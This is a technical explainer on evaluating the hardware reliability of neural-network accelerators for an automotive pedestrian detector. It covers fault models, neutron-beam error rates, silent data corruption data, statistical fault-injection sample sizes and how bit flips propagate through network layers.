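A GPU runs threads in groups called warps, usually of 32, which carry out the same instruction together on different data. The team divided the address of each corrupted output by 32 and recorded the remainder. Errors from the ordinary arithmetic units tended to recur every 4 addresses in 32-bit calculations, and errors from the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, tended to recur every 16. If errors fell at random, all remainders would be about equally common.

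This probably happens because several threads share the same hardware. If a broken multiplier serves threads 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 30, every fourth result is wrong in every warp that uses it. Independent random bit flips would not reproduce the resulting pattern, which could be stripes across an intermediate image or damage to one visual feature everywhere in the picture, depending on how the detector arranges its data in memory.

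#### Limits of the simulation

The study covers only permanent faults that hold a signal at a fixed value. It leaves out defects in which a signal arrives slightly too late or two wires touch, because commercial simulators generally do not model them. The team argues that these defects would spread along the same paths and leave similar traces, which is plausible, but the team did not test it. The micro-benchmarks are also far simpler than a detector, in which later layers may remove an error or spread it.

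### Why CPUs seem to favour single flips

The NVIDIA team contrasts its result with the single-bit share on ordinary processors (CPUs), which ranges from 72% to 98% depending on the number format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported these figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, after testing more than one million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud and closely examining 27 defective ones.

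Part of the difference may be real, because one control circuit in a GPU serves many threads. But the two studies also counted errors differently. Wang and colleagues calculated the 72% to 98% only for errors with a repeating pattern, in which the same bits flipped in more than 5% of the errors from one test on one processor. They left out irregular errors and the eight processors whose defects affected the consistency of shared data rather than arithmetic. Their chips had also passed factory tests, whereas the simulated faults were spread across the GPU's logic and probably included many that such tests would catch.

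Across the studies, floating-point errors fall mostly in the mantissa. On the Alibaba CPUs, about 80% of the errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers changed the value by less than 5%, but about 40% of the errors in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%. The floating-point result may therefore not apply to the car's accelerator if it calculates with integers.

### Measuring an error rate in a neutron beam

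Simulation shows what a fault does, but not how often faults occur. For soft errors, engineers measure the rate by putting a working chip in a beam of neutrons. At sea level, about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, so a chip might run for centuries before showing an error. *Improving AI reliability for space and safety-critical applications* (Oliver, 2024) describes ChipIr, a British beamline that produces neutrons similar to those in the atmosphere at up to a billion times the natural intensity.

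Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested GPUs there and at Los Alamos in the United States. A test of this kind runs as follows:

1. The team runs the network without the beam and stores the correct output for each test image.
2. They place the chip in the beam and protect the equipment around it. With the older of the two GPUs, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a beam spot only 2 cm wide so that it would miss the separate memory chips.
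3. The network processes the same images repeatedly, and a computer compares each output with the stored one. The team keeps the flux, the number of neutrons per square centimetre per second, low enough that two neutrons rarely cause errors in one run. Here, errors occurred in fewer than one run in 1,000.
4. A watchdog program restarts the network if it hangs, and a remote power switch restarts the computer if that hangs too. The team counts these events as DUEs.
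5. The team multiplies the flux by the exposure time to get the fluence, the total number of neutrons per square centimetre, and divides the error count by it.

The result is called the cross-section and is an area. It can be pictured as the size of the target that a neutron has to hit to cause an error. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives errors per hour, and multiplying again by a billion gives FIT:

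cross-section (cm²) = number of errors / fluence

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10^9

The 13 applies at sea level. An aircraft at cruising altitude meets many more neutrons and needs a larger number.

#### Results for Google's edge TPU

*High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues, 2022) reports neutron tests of the Coral edge TPU, a small accelerator that calculates with 8-bit integers. This TPU is more like the chip in the example car than a data-centre GPU is. The tests at ChipIr lasted more than 241 hours and reached a fluence of 3.41 × 10^12 neutrons per square centimetre, equivalent to about 30 million years of exposure at sea level.

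The image classifier ResNet-50 had an SDC cross-section of 16.81 × 10^(−9) cm², which gives 16.81 × 13, or about 219 FIT. The paper reports about 270 FIT, which does not quite follow from its measurements. The same calculation gives the following rates for the four networks supplied by Google, where critical SDCs include large shifts in an object's position.

| Network | Task | SDC rate | Critical share | Critical SDC rate |
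|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.1 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.2 FIT |
| SSD MobileNet V2 | Detection | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 5 FIT |
| SSDLite MobileDet | Detection | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The two detectors have almost the same SDC rate, but MobileDet has about seven times as many critical errors. Rech Junior and colleagues suggest this is because MobileDet has half as many output values, so each one matters more. MobileDet's 34 FIT is over three times the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for all the hardware behind an ASIL D safety goal, although only some of these errors would put anybody in danger.

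The smallest shares are uncertain. If the 16 programs tested at ChipIr received equal fluence, the 0.11% for ResNet-50 represents only about four critical errors.

The team also ran single convolutions, the operation that takes up most of such a network's computation. In 52% to 74% of the corrupted outputs, depending on the type and size of convolution, only one number was wrong. In 91% of the SDCs, the wrong value was off by exactly 1, such as 81 instead of 80. Flipping a random bit in an 8-bit output would change it by 1 only one time in eight, so the usual model overestimates the size of a typical error on this chip.

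Slow neutrons, which the main beam test mostly excluded, can also cause errors. For the two detectors in the table, the SDC cross-sections were about 25 times smaller with slow neutrons than in the main test. However, the number of slow neutrons depends on a chip's surroundings, and the team gives no FIT rate for them.

#### Results for GPUs

GPUs showed larger and more structured errors. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on GPUs in a neutron beam, a single neutron usually corrupted several output values, often in a line or a rectangular block. Block errors, which come from faults in scheduling or running a group of threads, are the most worrying for a detector.

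The error-correcting code (ECC) in a GPU's memory does little against such faults. In the detector YOLOv1, the share of SDCs that were critical rose from 8% with ECC off to 61% with it on, because ECC removed many harmless memory errors but left those from logic. In the newer YOLOv3, which the team tested only with ECC on, 21% of SDCs were critical in 16-bit arithmetic and 27% in 32-bit.

A higher critical share does not necessarily mean more critical errors. Rech, a co-author of the GPU study, writes that turning ECC off gives about ten times as many SDCs. At that rate, 100 SDCs without ECC, 8 of them critical, would become 10 with ECC, about 6 of them critical, so ECC would slightly reduce the danger. The GPU study itself reports only a 21% fall in SDCs for YOLOv1. Combined with the critical shares, that would mean ECC made critical errors about six times as frequent, which is hard to believe.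 The safer conclusion is that ECC removes far more harmless errors than critical ones.

The team then used software to imitate the beam results in YOLOv3. They compared four fault models: flipping one bit, replacing one value with a random number, replacing a result in all 32 threads of a warp with random numbers, and replacing it in all 32 with zeros. Together, the models produced critical errors at about the rate measured in the beam. That rate was 8.66 times the rate from single-bit flips alone in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.53 times in 16-bit arithmetic.

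This is the strongest evidence against relying on single-bit flips for a GPU, but it doesn't establish the right mixture of fault models. The team injected the same number of faults with each fault model instead of estimating how common each type is, so the close match may be partly luck. They also used only images that had produced critical errors in the beam, which may have raised the rates.

#### What a beam leaves out

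A beam test exposes the whole chip to neutrons, including circuits that no software tool can reach, but the team sees only the final output and cannot tell which circuit a neutron hit. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so an evaluator cannot use their GPU results in a FIT budget. A neutron beam test measures soft errors, so it cannot estimate how many chips leave the factory with a defect.

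Simulating the chip's registers can supply some of the missing detail. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, flipped single bits in a simulated 8-bit accelerator. Faults in its 8-bit registers rarely changed a classification. Faults in the 32-bit accumulators, which add up long series of products, were more dangerous because these registers can hold much larger numbers and keep an error for longer. In the worst cases, flipping an accumulator bit changed the classification about 25% of the time for a simple digit classifier, 2.5% for a more redundant network on the same digits, and 30% for a similar network on harder images.

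An evaluator who flips bits only in the detector's 8-bit weights would miss these faults. But the networks in the study were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a pedestrian detector.

### How often data centres see silent errors

Data-centre reports give some idea of how common defective chips are. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption (SDC) at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors in the past. Wang and colleagues found that 3.61 in 10,000 CPUs caused SDC, ranging from 0.08 to 9.29 depending on the chip design. These figures are shares of devices, not rates per hour, so they cannot go directly into a FIT budget.

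Mitra and colleagues also measured how often known defective chips at Google gave wrong outputs. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking for CPUs and 916,000 for machine-learning accelerators, or roughly one every 45 to 50 days. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective in this way, the average across all accelerators is about 900 FIT. That is similar to the SDC rates of the edge TPU's detectors in the beam, though the comparison is rough because it uses a median and a different chip.

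However, neutrons strike every car's chip at about the same rate, while nearly all the errors from manufacturing defects would occur in one car out of a thousand.

Large training runs show the same concentration. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. SDC and other numerical errors caused 37 of its 678 unexpected interruptions, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than 10 million. A warp also has 32 threads, which fits the regular patterns in the GPU simulation but doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

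*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites two further reports. Google encountered SDC about every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta recorded six cases in 54 days of training. Meta's run used 16,000 GPUs, so this is about 290 FIT per GPU.

That is probably an underestimate, because it counts only errors that interrupted training and were later traced to SDC. The number of defective machines found also depends on the test. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's own screening caught more than twice as much SDC as the chip vendor's tool.

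#### From data centres to cars

A defective chip's error rate depends heavily on the program it runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated a test that a processor had already failed, the error recurred more than once a minute in about half of the cases. That rate is far above Google's median, presumably because Google ran many programs that seldom used the defective circuit. A pedestrian detector repeats nearly the same calculations 30 times a second. If those calculations use the defective circuit, errors may be frequent; otherwise, they may never appear.

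The error rate also grew exponentially with temperature in six of the 27 CPUs that Wang and colleagues studied. In one test, a processor made errors only above 59°C, despite days of testing below that temperature. Data centres keep their temperature steady, but a car may start in frost and later stand in the sun, so data-centre figures could understate the problem in cars. But car makers may screen their chips more strictly. None of these reports covers cars, so an evaluator should treat one defective chip in a thousand as a case to test rather than a forecast.

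*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) models a defect that comes and goes by giving it an activation rate *r*, the probability that it corrupts a result in a training step that uses the faulty part. A permanent fault that always shows has *r* = 1, and one that depends on temperature or data has a much smaller *r*. Nobody knows the true rate for a given chip, so the study tests a wide range of values.

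One study took the shape of each error from detailed simulations of an NVIDIA GPU, but gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, which shares several authors with that study, found that single-bit flips were a minority. The right proportion of single-bit flips is therefore unsettled even within one company.

### Matching the fault model to the hardware

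The single-bit model can be too mild or too harsh, depending on the hardware. On a GPU, it misses errors that spread over many values and can greatly underestimate critical failures. When applied to the outputs of an edge TPU, it overstates the size of the typical error. It is reasonable for unprotected memory and for the registers of a simple accelerator, if the evaluator includes the accumulators.

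The choice of fault model therefore depends on where in the hardware the fault starts. To model defects that come and go, the evaluator can combine any row for a permanent fault with a range of activation rates.

| Hardware location | Suitable fault model | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory without ECC | Flip one random bit and leave it wrong until the software rewrites the value | Rech |
| Memory with ECC | Treat one flip per word as corrected and two as a DUE; test three or more as a rare source of SDC | Altenbernd and colleagues |
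| Registers of an 8-bit accelerator | Flip one bit at a random moment, including in the 32-bit accumulators | Jonckers and colleagues |
| Outputs of an 8-bit accelerator, if the registers are out of reach | Usually change one value by 1; sometimes change it by a larger power of two or corrupt a block | Rech Junior and colleagues |
| GPU arithmetic units, permanent fault | Flip one or more bits, mostly in the mantissa, at regularly spaced outputs | *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* |
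| GPU tensor cores, permanent fault | Flip the same bit across small patches of the output matrix; occasionally insert NaN or infinity | *LLM-PRISM* and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* |
| GPU caches and data buffers, permanent fault | Flip several bits in many values, for example along a whole matrix row | *LLM-PRISM* and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* |
| GPU scheduler and control logic, soft error | Replace a result in all 32 threads of a warp with random numbers or zeros | Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues |
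| GPU scheduler and control logic, permanent fault | Replace 20% to 75% of one multiprocessor's output with zeros or with values from the previous frame | *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* for the zeros; the old values are an untested extension |

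## Planning and running a fault-injection campaign

After choosing a fault model, an evaluator runs a fault-injection campaign by injecting many faults of that type into the pedestrian detector, one at a time, and counting how often the detector fails.

### The procedure

1. **Record a fault-free reference run.** The evaluator runs the detector on every chosen image and stores the boxes, labels and scores. It is worth doing this twice. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so outputs can differ slightly without any fault, and a strict comparison would count the difference as corruption.
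2. **Choose the injection level.** The fault can go into a circuit, a processor instruction or the network software.
3. **Draw fault sites and inputs at random.** This requires a list of all possible faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, studied permanent faults in ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights of 32 bits. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, which gives 17,174,144 faults. For transient faults, the list also has to include every moment at which a fault could strike. *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis for ISO 26262, therefore draws random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle.
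4. **Inject one fault and run the detector.** A watchdog ends the run if the program hangs. The evaluator then restores the original value, because otherwise the faults pile up.
5. **Classify the outcome.** It is masked, a DUE, a tolerable SDC or a critical SDC, according to the failure criterion fixed beforehand. A stuck-at fault that holds a bit at the value it already has is masked, and it stays in the count.
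6. **Report the rate with its uncertainty.** The report gives a margin of error and a confidence level, and also names the fault model, the injection level and the images.

### Three levels of injection

| | Circuit | Processor instruction | Network software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator corrupts | A signal or register in a simulated or emulated chip | A register or an instruction's result on a real processor | A weight, an intermediate value or an operation's output |
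| Cost | Very slow runs | Moderate, but needs the processor | Fast and cheap |
| Realism | Medium to high | Intermediate | Low |
| Available | Once a detailed hardware description exists, often only inside the chip company | Once the program runs on the processor | As soon as the network exists |
| Example tools | Commercial logic simulators such as Z01X | NVBitFI | PyTorchFI, TensorFI, MRFI |

Circuit-level simulation needs no special equipment, but it is very slow. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*, cite a case in which one run of a seven-layer network took about 25 minutes. At that speed, 16,600 injections on one image each would take about 288 days on a single machine. Evaluators therefore often simulate only a small part of the chip, record the resulting error patterns, and inject those patterns into the network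 software.

A detailed circuit model can also give the wrong answer. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, tested a small matrix-multiplication unit in several ways. In a logic simulation, 64% of the faults in its 32-bit version reached the output, compared with only 5% in an emulation on reconfigurable hardware. They link the gap to the different number of storage cells in the two versions.

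NVBitFI injects faults by altering the instructions that a program runs on an NVIDIA GPU. It doesn't work on the example car's accelerator, so the evaluator would need a comparable tool from the chip's maker.

The network-level tools differ mainly in the framework they support and what they can corrupt. PyTorchFI changes weights and intermediate values in networks written in the PyTorch framework. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes another PyTorch tool. It reads the faults from a separate configuration file, imitates integer number formats and records how far an error spreads through the layers. In the paper's test, injecting one fault lengthened a GPU run from 86.8 to 87.9 seconds.

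In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) describe a tool for injecting faults into TensorFlow networks. The tool copies the network's graph of operations and corrupts the outputs of operations in the copy. In their tests, this made runs about 77 times slower on average, although 10,000 injections still usually took only three to four hours. The tool treats stored weights as correct, so it is not suitable for testing bit flips in weight memory.

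Huang and colleagues also compared MRFI with a simulator that models an accelerator's architecture and found similar trends. Both tests used bit flips, so the agreement supports the way MRFI injects flips but is weak evidence about faults that corrupt many values at once.

### What happened when the level changed

In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies* (2024), Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues ran campaigns at two levels on the same three image classifiers. They tested each classifier without protection and with three software protections that limit how large intermediate values can grow. At the network level, they used a version of PyTorchFI to corrupt single bits in the weights. At the instruction level, they adapted NVBitFI to hold bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units used by one GPU thread.

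At the network level, at most about 10% of the faults changed a classification, and none crashed the program. At the instruction level, up to 31% changed a classification. Up to 47.5% of the register faults ended in a crash or hang, mostly because the program tried to use an invalid memory address. A network-level tool does not alter memory addresses, so it cannot produce such crashes.

Some of this gap arises because a broken arithmetic unit can corrupt many results in one run, while a weight fault starts with one wrong number. Esposito and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which they measured how often each permanent fault changed a bit and then flipped a similar share of bits at the network level.

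The protections still came out in a different order. For the classifier ResNet18, at an error rate of one bit in 100,000, accuracy changed as follows:

| Protection | Accuracy with bit flips in weights | Accuracy with permanent faults in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Ranger | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.6% | 71.7% |

An evaluator who tested only the weights would have chosen Ranger, which made matters much worse when an arithmetic unit was faulty. For another classifier, MobileNetV2, the paper's results section and conclusion both have the best protection changing between the two levels, but they contradict each other on which is best at each level. The evidence that the ranking changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular protection.

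The instruction-level campaign took about 96 hours and the network-level one about 3, but they ran on different computers. For the pedestrian detector, a sensible plan is to search broadly at the network level and then repeat a smaller sample closer to the hardware. Repeating the sample matters most before comparing protections or stating a crash rate.

### How many faults to inject

A large network has too many possible faults to inject them all, so evaluators inject a random sample. *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle et al., 2009) shows how to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen margin of error and confidence level.

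Let *N* be the number of possible faults, *n* the number injected, and *p* the true share that cause a failure. If the evaluator repeated the campaign many times, the measured share would vary with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Since no fault is drawn twice, the variation is smaller by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which reaches zero when the sample includes every fault. The margin of error *e* is *t* standard deviations, where *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%:

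e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

The evaluator doesn't know *p* in advance. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this value gives the largest sample and is the safe choice. When *N* is very large, the formula approaches t² p(1 − p)/e². For a margin of 1% at 99% confidence, this is

2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 16,641

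ResNet-20 has 17 million possible faults and requires 16,625 injections. MobileNetV2 has about eight times as many possible faults, 141 million, but requires 16,639 injections, only 14 more.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked the method by injecting every fault into both networks, which took about 37 days for one and 54 for the other. They stress that a sample drawn from the whole network supports a conclusion only about the whole network. Of the 16,625 injections in ResNet-20, 27 fall in the first layer, where the margin could be as wide as 25 percentage points. A 1% margin for every layer takes 307,650 injections, and a 1% margin for every bit position in every layer takes 4.9 million, more than a quarter of all the faults.

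Estimating *p* beforehand reduced the last figure to 207,837. Bits whose flips barely change a weight rarely cause failures, so the formula can use a *p* well below 0.5 for them.

### When failures are rare

Suppose that one fault in 100,000 makes the detector fail. A campaign of 16,641 injections would then produce 0.17 failures on average, and about 85% of such campaigns would produce none, giving a reported result of "0% ± 1%". If the accelerator has a raw error rate of 1,000 FIT, the true failure rate is 0.01 FIT, but the reported range runs from 0 to 10 FIT, which is the entire ASIL D hardware target.

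Recalculating the margin of error from the measured failure rate makes the problem worse. With no failures, the measured rate p is 0, so p(1 − p) and the margin are also 0, as if the campaign had proved that the detector never fails.

The same tests are better used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* injections is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 1% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 99% confidence, approximately 4.6/n. After 16,641 injections without a failure, the bound is 0.028%, or 0.28 FIT in the example. This is 36 times tighter than the 1% margin and requires no extra injections.

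The hardware budget then determines how large the campaign must be. If the accelerator has a raw error rate of 1,000 FIT and may contribute only 1 FIT of dangerous failures, the evaluator has to show that fewer than one fault in 1,000 is dangerous. This takes about 4,600 injections without a dangerous failure. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 460,000 such injections, and a detector whose true rate is one in 100,000 would pass that test only 1% of the time.

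An evaluator who needs an estimate instead of a bound should set the margin as a fraction of the rate. For small *p*, a relative margin *r* requires about t²/(r²p) injections. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within half its value at 99% confidence takes about 2.7 million injections, which would produce about 27 failures.

For failure rates that are low but not tiny, working in stages greatly reduces the number of injections needed. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues start with a wide margin and p = 0.5, then use the measured rate to plan the next batch. Estimating ResNet-20's true failure rate of 1.16% to within 0.1% took about 70,000 injections on average, compared with 1.5 million when the evaluator fixes the number in advance with p = 0.5. The method needs a safeguard for very rare failures,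 because a first batch of about 670 injections may contain no failures, and the campaign would then end because the calculated margin would meet the target.

### TreeFI

Rare failures are also easier to measure if the evaluator knows which faults are likely to cause them. Earlier methods divided faults by layer and bit position. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also divides them by the value they corrupt, because flipping a given bit affects different numbers very differently. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous, but it turns 0 into 2 and shrinks 3 to almost 0.

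1. **Value histogram.** The evaluator runs the fault-free network on a set of images and counts how often each value occurs at the output of each layer. For faults in weights, the values come directly from the stored network.
2. **Intervals.** For each layer and bit position, a regression tree splits the range of values wherever the size of the change caused by the flip shifts markedly. A regression tree is a simple model that repeatedly cuts a range in two, so that the cases in each part are as alike as possible. This step needs no fault injection, and it produced at most about 15 intervals for each combination of layer and bit.
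3. **Risk score.** Each interval receives a score between 0 and 1:

   r = σ(s × (L − log₁₀(γ × a_max)))

Here *L* is the average logarithm of the change caused by the flip, *a_max* is the largest fault-free value in the layer, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The setting *s* controls how sharply the score rises, and γ controls where it rises, with the score reaching 0.5 when the typical change is γ times *a_max*.
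4. **Stratified allocation.** Each interval gets a number of injections proportional to W × √(r(1 − r)), where *W* is the share of values that fall in the interval. Common intervals and those with an uncertain outcome therefore get more injections.
5. **Weighted estimate.** The evaluator measures the failure rate in each interval, multiplies it by *W* and adds up the results.

An invented example for one bit position shows why the last step matters.

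| Interval | Share of values (W) | Risk score | Injections | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.02 | 430 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 0.50 | 540 | 108 (20%) |
| C | 5% | 0.98 | 30 | 27 (90%) |

Weighting each interval's failure rate by how often its values occur gives an estimate of 0.70 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.5%. Dividing all 135 failures by all 1,000 injections would give 13.5%, which is too high because the campaign deliberately tested interval B more often than its values occur.

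#### The check and the savings

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, a classifier small enough for an exhaustive campaign on its activations (the intermediate values between layers). TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive campaign, and its average errors were well within the 1% target. It needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The older method, which estimates *p* for each bit beforehand, needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and was less accurate in the most vulnerable layers.

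Across five networks, TreeFI needed on average 44.9 times fewer activation injections than that older method. For faults in weights, it needed on average 11.2 times fewer injections across three networks, but the campaigns covered only 10 layers of one network and 6 of another. Both figures are for 99% confidence and a 1% margin of error, so they do not show how well TreeFI measures a rate of one in 100,000.

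Much of the gain in accuracy came from the weighting. When the team applied the same weights to the older method's results on a larger network, the two methods' estimates matched. An evaluator may therefore be able to improve the estimates from an old campaign without injecting new faults, provided the log includes the original values.

The main risk is that the score, which is a prediction, may be wrong. An interval with a score close to 0 or 1 gets few injections because its outcome is supposedly predictable, so there may be too few tests to correct a wrong score. The team tried 88 combinations of *s* and γ on ResNet8, and 28 missed the 1% target somewhere. Every combination with *s* of 3 or less met the target, and the main experiments used *s* = 2.

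All the tests injected single bit flips into 32-bit numbers, and single bit flips are a poor match for many real faults. Bires and colleagues expect TreeFI to work for integers too, but the savings would probably be smaller. In an 8-bit integer, flipping a given bit always changes the number by the same amount, so there is less difference between values for TreeFI to exploit.

Calculating confidence limits also requires care when a campaign divides the faults into groups, because some groups may produce no failures. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) gives methods for this case.

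### Common mistakes

Many campaigns inject thousands of faults but use very few images. In the TensorFI study, Chen and colleagues made 1,000 injections on each of only ten inputs for every setting. Error bars from such a campaign account for variation between faults but not between inputs, so the failure rate can jump when someone repeats the campaign with other images.

Faults can be much more likely to change an image's classification when confidence is low. Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected faults into two image classifiers and measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the top two classes. When the gap was below 0.01, about half of the faults changed the classification, compared with an average over all images of 4.5% for one network and 2.7% for the other.

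In a neutron-beam test with sets of 32 images, the least confident images produced 7.8 times as many critical errors as randomly chosen ones. This factor is rough, because the published measurements imply only about two critical errors for each random set on one of the networks. A large enough random sample gives a fair estimate of the average, but a set of 32 may contain hardly any close calls. For the pedestrian detector, these are images in which a person's score is just above the threshold. The evaluator can sample them separately and weight the results by how often they occur on the road.

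Another common mistake is to treat repeated inputs under one weight fault as independent tests. Suppose an evaluator injects 100 weight faults, runs 1,000 images with each, and finds a failure rate of 5%. Treating the 100,000 results as independent gives a margin of error of 0.18 percentage points at 99% confidence. But results under the same fault are correlated, because a harmful fault tends to cause failures on many images. If *m* is the number of images per fault and ρ is the correlation between two results under the same fault, the effective number of independent tests is the number of results divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the campaign is equivalent to only about 200 independent tests, and the margin of error is 4 percentage points.

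This mistake becomes apparent when a second campaign with new faults gives a result far outside the first one's margin of error. One remedy is to count each fault as a single trial, as Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues did when they ran all 10,000 test images for every fault. Another is to sample in stages and calculate the confidence interval for that sampling design. *Estimation of coverage probabilities for dependability validation of fault-tolerant computing systems* (Constantinescu, 1994) applied this method to fault injection.

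Averages can hide the most dangerous faults. If 1,000 faults make the detector miss 0.1% of pedestrians on average, each fault may make it miss one pedestrian in 1,000, or a single fault may make it miss every pedestrian while the other 999 have no effect. Sorting the faults by the damage they do shows which is the case. For this reason, *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the largest error beside the average.

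Other mistakes are easier to spot in the logs:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Ranking layers with a sample meant for the whole network | The order changes with a new random seed |
| Screening for sensitive layers, then reporting their failure rate as the network's | The rate is far above that of a random sample from all layers |
| Leaving out faults that had no effect | The log has fewer outcomes than injections |
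| Failing to restore the corrupted value | The failure rate climbs during the campaign, and the reference images no longer give the stored outputs |
| Concluding from a network-level campaign that faults never crash the program | The log has no crashes under any setting |
| Stopping because the calculated margin is zero | The log has no failures at all |

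## What injected faults do to neural networks

A fault-injection log records how often the pedestrian detector failed, but not why. To judge whether the failure counts are plausible or would hold for another network, the evaluator has to know how an error moves through the layers.

### Following a wrong value through the layers

In the earlier example, a bit flip turned a weight of 0.5 into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The network first multiplies this weight by an input. If the input is 0, the product is still 0, so the fault has no effect there. If the input is 0.3, the product is about 5 × 10^37. If the input is 2 or more, the product is too large for a 32-bit number and becomes infinity.

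A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one bad weight can damage a whole feature map, the grid of outputs for one learned visual feature. A bad activation (an intermediate value) starts at a single position, but with 3 × 3 filters it can reach 9 positions in each map of the next layer and 25 in the layer after that.

When the network adds hundreds of products together, an error of 0.01 in one of them may make no difference, but an error of 10^37 outweighs all the other products.

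Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded during training, then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. The recorded values do not adapt to a faulty input, so this step can enlarge an error. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, found that it widened the range of values throughout their network and could push very large errors to infinity. The γ factors were also the most sensitive parameters. If γ lies between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit produces NaN, which spreads to the whole output.

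The batch normalisation parameters that *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) calls resilient are the recorded mean and variance, not γ, so the paper does not seem to contradict this. Dividing by a hugely inflated variance only flattens one feature map.

The activation function comes next. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It therefore turns an error of −10^37 into zero, so the network loses only one feature at one position, but it passes +10^37 on unchanged. Hong and colleagues called a weight vulnerable if flipping one particular bit of it reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In a small digit classifier, 50% of the weights were vulnerable with ReLU and 99% with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through.

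Pooling shrinks a feature map by combining neighbouring values. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so it removes large negative errors and preserves large positive ones. Average pooling over four values divides an error in one of them by four, which reduces an error of 0.4 to 0.1 but still leaves an error of 10^37 enormous.

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so errors in the scores don't affect its output unless they change which class ranks first. An object detector can go wrong in more ways because it compares many scores with a threshold and removes overlapping boxes.

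#### Predicting a failure rate without injecting faults

The effect of a fault in the last layer is sometimes simple enough to calculate. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues studied a U-Net, a network that assigns one of six classes, such as road or sky, to every pixel of a driving image. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips into its 31 million parameters but measured the effects on only ten images.

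The last layer adds one constant, called a bias, to the score of each class. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes it enormous, so every pixel gets that class. Flipping the same bit of a negative bias means that no pixel does. The share of pixels that change is therefore one minus the class's usual share in the first case, and the usual share in the second. Averaged over the six biases, this gives

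(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 = 37.29%

The fault-injection campaign measured 34%. The team attributes the gap mainly to chance, because the random flips did not hit the six biases equally often.

### Which bit flips

In five networks for which Hong and colleagues report the direction of the flip, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1. In weights, the damaging flip is nearly always in the top exponent bit, because the next few exponent bits of a typical weight are already 1. Qutub and colleagues found the same in object detectors. Activations vary more in size, and flipping any of their top three exponent bits could create false objects.

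The top exponent bit is one of the 32 bits in a weight, or 3.1%. Flipping random weight bits will therefore often produce a failure rate of a few percent, however severe the failures are.

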